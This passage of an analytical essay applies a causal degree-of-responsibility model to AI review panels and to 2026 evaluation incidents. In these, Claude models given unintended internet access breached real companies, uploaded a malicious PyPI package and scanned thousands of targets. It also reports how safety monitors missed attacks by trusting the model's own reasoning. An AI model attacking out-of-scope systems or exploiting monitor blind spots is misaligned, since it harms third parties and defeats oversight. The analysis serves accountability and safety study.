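|---|---|---|---|
| Holds a veto | V1 × V2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser who would have been followed | V1 × A | 1 | 1 |
| Adviser who would have been overruled | V1 | 1 | 0 |
| Can approve in the first reviewer's place | 1 − (1 − V1) × (1 − V2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Adding a reviewer lowers an existing reviewer's degree of responsibility only if more reviewers would then have to block the release to stop it. This happens in the last row, where the developer can go to whichever reviewer says yes, and when a panel that decides by majority gets larger. Adding an adviser whom the company would overrule doesn't change anyone's degree of responsibility or protect anyone.

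Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged, as Anthropic puts it, to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor under such a pledge could belong in the second or third row of the table, because the pledge does not specify what a company will do when the auditor objects.

People may check less carefully when they know that someone else is also checking. The equations don't include this effect, so an extra veto appears to have no downside by this measure, because it adds protection without lowering anyone's degree of responsibility.

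### The evaluations that reached the internet

During safety tests of Claude in 2026, two companies failed to prevent a harm that either could have prevented. Anthropic had hired Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, to provide capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into a machine to find a hidden piece of information, called the flag.

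Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains what went wrong. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were in fact connected to the internet. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, each involving a different real organization:

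- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. This happened in four runs, which obtained credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
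- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In a September reassessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the July review had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems.

Both companies say nobody meant to leave the internet connection open in these tests. Anthropic attributes it to a misunderstanding between them and says neither knew about the misconfiguration. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the real company whose name matched a fictional one. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name does not belong to a real company or website, but it missed this domain, which was not widely known. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to finish a round of tests with thousands of simulations.

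### Grading the missed checks

For the Opus 4.7 incident, a simple model has one variable for each check. Each variable is 1 if the check would have stopped the attack and 0 if nobody made it:

breach = (1 − isolation) × (1 − name check) × (1 − scope) × (1 − monitoring) × (1 − earlier review)

All five variables were 0, so the breach occurred. The case follows rule A, with missed checks in place of approvals, so each missed check has a degree of responsibility of 1.

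But the equation assumes that every check would have worked. The table lists the checks, with the assumption behind each.

| Missed check | Who could have made it | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether the machines could reach the internet | either company | someone would have closed the connection before the runs |
| Find the real domain with the fictional name | Irregular | the model would not have attacked another real target |
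| State which systems were in scope | Anthropic, in its prompt | the model would have kept to the scope |
| Watch the runs as they happened | either company | someone would have recognized the attack and stopped it in time |
| Review the transcripts or network logs of earlier runs | either company | the review would have found the January incident |

The safest assumption is that isolating the machines from the internet, as intended, would have prevented all of the incidents. Anthropic believes this, and the models used an open connection, so they did not have to break out. But if neither company knew about the connection, asking the other whether the machines were isolated would probably have produced a confident wrong answer. To find the connection, someone had to try to reach an outside address from the machines. Either company could have done that, so each has a degree of responsibility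 of 1 for not doing it.

It is less certain that the missed name check caused the harm. A different fictional name would have removed the coincidence that led Opus 4.7 to the real company. But Irregular reports that one model strayed to another site with only a somewhat similar name, and in the third incident the research model searched for other targets when it could not reach its own. If Opus 4.7 would have done the same, changing the name would only have shifted the breach to another company. The missed check would then be a cause of the harm to the first company, but not of the fact that a breach occurred.

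Stating the scope in the prompt might have restrained one model but not another. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly said which systems were in and out of scope. When its researchers reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model continued the attack significantly less often. But Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs of a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. That figure is probably too high, since an automated tester was trying to provoke such behavior, but it suggests that a written limit is weak protection against that model. Omitting the scope from the prompt could therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first incident and 0 in the second.

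Live monitoring needed more than someone watching. Irregular says that the attacks occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary alarms go off constantly in these tests because the models are supposed to be attacking something. If a person would have ignored one more ordinary alarm, and a better alarm would have been useless with nobody on duty, then preventing the breach required both a better alarm and someone to respond. Each of the two omissions then has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

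Reviewing earlier runs could have prevented only the later incidents. Someone who found the January attack soon after it happened could have had the connection closed before the attacks that Anthropic dates to April and later. But Anthropic's search in July missed the January incident because it covered only runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet. A routine review might have missed it for the same reason.

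Anthropic also ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models. Its classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, would have flagged more than 40% of the steps in each of the three transcripts it tested. They would also have blocked the exercise from the start, so Anthropic could not realistically have run the test with them on. Their absence is a but-for cause, but Anthropic left them off deliberately.

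The same is true of the victims' security. The models got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and Irregular says the company with the matching name lacked several common protections. If a stronger password would have kept the model out, the weak one has a degree of responsibility of 1. But that company had no duty to prepare for a badly isolated test run by strangers.

### The model's own part

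In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had treated the real systems as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had since concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward finishing the task and that the models acted recklessly.

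The September account makes Mythos 5's conduct a variable in the structural model, whereas the July account treated it as following from the open connection and the prompt. If Mythos 5 had given up when it found that it needed a phone number and an email address to publish its package, nobody would have installed it. So Mythos 5's persistence has a degree of responsibility of 1, like the open connection. If AI systems cannot have duties, as Porter and colleagues argue, we then have to ask about the duties of the people who trained and approved Mythos 5.

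Anthropic reports a decision that closely resembles a review. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake and thinks this probably contributed to the model's poor behavior.

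The decision's degree of responsibility for the PyPI incident is uncertain. In tests at the time, both versions behaved similarly, with only slightly different rates, so the other version might have uploaded the package too. Removing the exercises may have made the attack more likely without being a but-for cause of it.

An AI model that stops by itself is not necessarily a reliable check either. In its July account, Anthropic credited the internal research model with ending its attack once it recognized that the target was real. When researchers later reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of cases. Anthropic now says the original result may have been lucky.

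### One evaluator and several companies

Other companies besides Anthropic were affected. According to The Record, Meta disclosed that one of its models had breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, and OpenAI acknowledged a similar incident. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI said that Irregular was running the tests and that a misconfigured environment gave the models internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than a set of independent model failures.

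The evaluator Irregular's failure to isolate the machines is a true but incomplete explanation of the breaches at the three companies. Isolation would have prevented all of them, so the failure has a degree of responsibility of 1 for each breach. But if a company could have tested the connection before handing over its model, its omission also has a degree of 1 for its own breach. Fixing the shared cause would do more good than any other single repair, but the fact that it is shared doesn't reduce the companies' degrees of responsibility.

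Anthropic took the opposite approach and said that it was making its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible way to approach repairs, because under rule A one party can prevent the harm alone. But it leaves out Irregular's share of the responsibility, just as blaming only Irregular would leave out Anthropic's.

Irregular also says that all the public disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says that its three original incidents involved three different scenarios. A critic quoted in The Record objected that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The count supports the critic, since we have to choose an outcome before grading responsibility for it. The open connection was a cause of every breach. The missed name was a cause of the Opus 4.7 incident, but Anthropic describes no matching name in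 the PyPI attack, so a better name check would not have prevented that attack.

The same list of missed checks cannot be used for every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so testing the connection would not have revealed a problem. Only limits on what the model could do online, or someone watching it, could have prevented those actions.

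### Whether a second AI reviewer would have noticed

A missing check is a cause only if it would have caught the problem. If a second reviewer would have made the same mistake as the first, failing to appoint one has a degree of responsibility of 0. Companies now use AI models to monitor other AI models, so responsibility for a missing check can depend on whether those models miss the same problems.

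Anthropic tested this after the fact by running two monitors over three of the transcripts. One was the auto-mode classifier from Claude Code, its programming tool, which checks each action before it happens. The other was an offline monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, which reads the record afterwards.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | would have blocked 66% of actions | would have blocked 55% | would have blocked 7% |
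| Offline monitor | missed the incident, flagging about 1% of actions | caught it, flagging about 50% | caught it |

The two monitors missed different incidents. If an alarm from either had been enough, as under rule A, they would have detected all three. If both had to raise an alarm, they would have detected only the Opus 4.7 incident. Three cases are far too few to measure how often such monitors miss the same incident. The offline monitor could only have limited the damage, since it reads the record after the event.

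The offline monitor read Mythos 5's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and judged the attack permissible on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. The monitor had in effect copied its conclusion from the model it was supposed to check, as reviewers 2 and 3 copy reviewer 1 in the panel.

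In the incident with the internal research model, the offline monitor caught the harm because the model wrote that it had caused it. Anthropic thinks the monitor would probably have missed the incident otherwise, so some monitor should still see the reasoning. If a second monitor did not see it, the two would at least not depend on the same evidence.

Mythos 5 produced a similar result. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of individual actions without the earlier transcript, the copies were much more likely than the original to identify the systems as real. So two copies of one model do not always make the same mistake, because their judgments also depend on what they have read beforehand. A copy that receives the raw evidence may be a better reviewer than one that receives another copy's conclusions.

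Different models from the same company also fail together in some situations and not in others. Anthropic cut the transcripts off just before a harmful action and let nine Claude models choose the next step. In the Mythos 5 transcript, Claude Opus 5 held back every time, while Mythos 5 held back 23% of the time. In the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model almost never held back, although the older Opus 4.6 did about 85% of the time. A company that chose Opus 5 as its second reviewer because of the first result would have had a poor safeguard in the second case.

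This experiment tested whether a model would continue an attack, not how it would review someone else's. Anthropic also asked the models directly whether the systems in the transcripts were real. In the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 acknowledged that the systems were real least often, at most about 22% of the time, whereas the newer Mythos 5.1 did so about 65% and 79% of the time. The offline monitor that missed the Mythos 5 incident used Opus 4.8. This is consistent with a shared blind spot, though a single incident cannot establish one.

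Anthropic's later search for further incidents has a related problem. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan selected. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, which is reassuring about incidents like those four. But if Claude tends to misread a certain kind of attack as part of an exercise, it could also miss such attacks when reviewing transcripts.

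### The records an investigator would need

An investigator checking the grades for the Irregular tests would need the history of the network settings, the written instructions the two companies exchanged, and the results of any test of the connection. Neither company's account quotes an agreement about who was supposed to isolate the machines. Irregular now plans a clearer process for documenting how each exercise works and the assumptions behind it, which suggests that the earlier documents left room for the misunderstanding.

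Anthropic has released only the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package. In July it said that it could not yet release the others because it had to protect the affected organizations. It later agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from this investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

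When investigating a model's approval, the hardest fact to establish is whether the company would have followed an objection that nobody made. The best evidence would be a record of earlier objections and what happened to each. An investigator would also need the dates on which reviewers received the model and the Risk Report, since a reviewer who saw them only after the release could not have stopped it. Even evaluators with the best access may be unable to see some relevant material. METR's team inside Anthropic cannot see legally privileged documents, which could include advice about whether to release the model.

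Redactions limit what outsiders can check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public Risk Report understated how much its research was accelerating, and that redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold the details, but outside readers then have to trust METR's judgment about evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

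It would help to write down who has to do what before a test begins. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that when several organizations deploy AI agents in a shared environment, none of them can control the whole system alone. The Irregular tests had a similar problem even though they ran only one agent at a time, because Irregular built the environment and Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt.

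*Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, by Ryan, Porter and colleagues, proposes a notation for such records. Each entry names an actor, a type of responsibility, and a decision, action or omission. For these tests, one entry might name Irregular as responsible for isolating the machines, and another might name Anthropic as responsible for trying to reach the internet from them before the first run. Ryan and colleagues intend these records to form part of a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. A court could later use the safety case to decide who had neglected a duty.
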